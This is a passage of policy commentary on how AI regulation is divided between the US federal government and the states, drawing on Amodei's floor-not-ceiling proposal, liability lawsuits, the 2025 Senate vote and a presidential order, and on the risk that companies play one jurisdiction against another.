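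Part of Amodei's November plan follows this principle, though he doesn't use the term. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says federal safety rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wants people to keep their right to sue AI companies that cause harm through carelessness, even if those companies obeyed every regulation. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, agrees with him on both points. Lawsuits give some power to people who hold no office, although they can't compensate anyone if humanity goes extinct.

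American politicians are divided over how freely states should be able to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. The argument has some force, especially for small firms, but a single set of rules also gives a national government a single way to pressure every company.

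Companies can exploit divided authority too. A state that wants a $10 billion data centre may offer weak rules to get it, and a state regulator with a dozen experts can't easily examine a company with thousands. People who fear extinction add that a dangerous training run needs only one willing host. Local bodies have some leverage, because a data centre needs land, water and a connection to the power grid. A county can refuse these without gaining power over other counties, but the developer may build in the next one.
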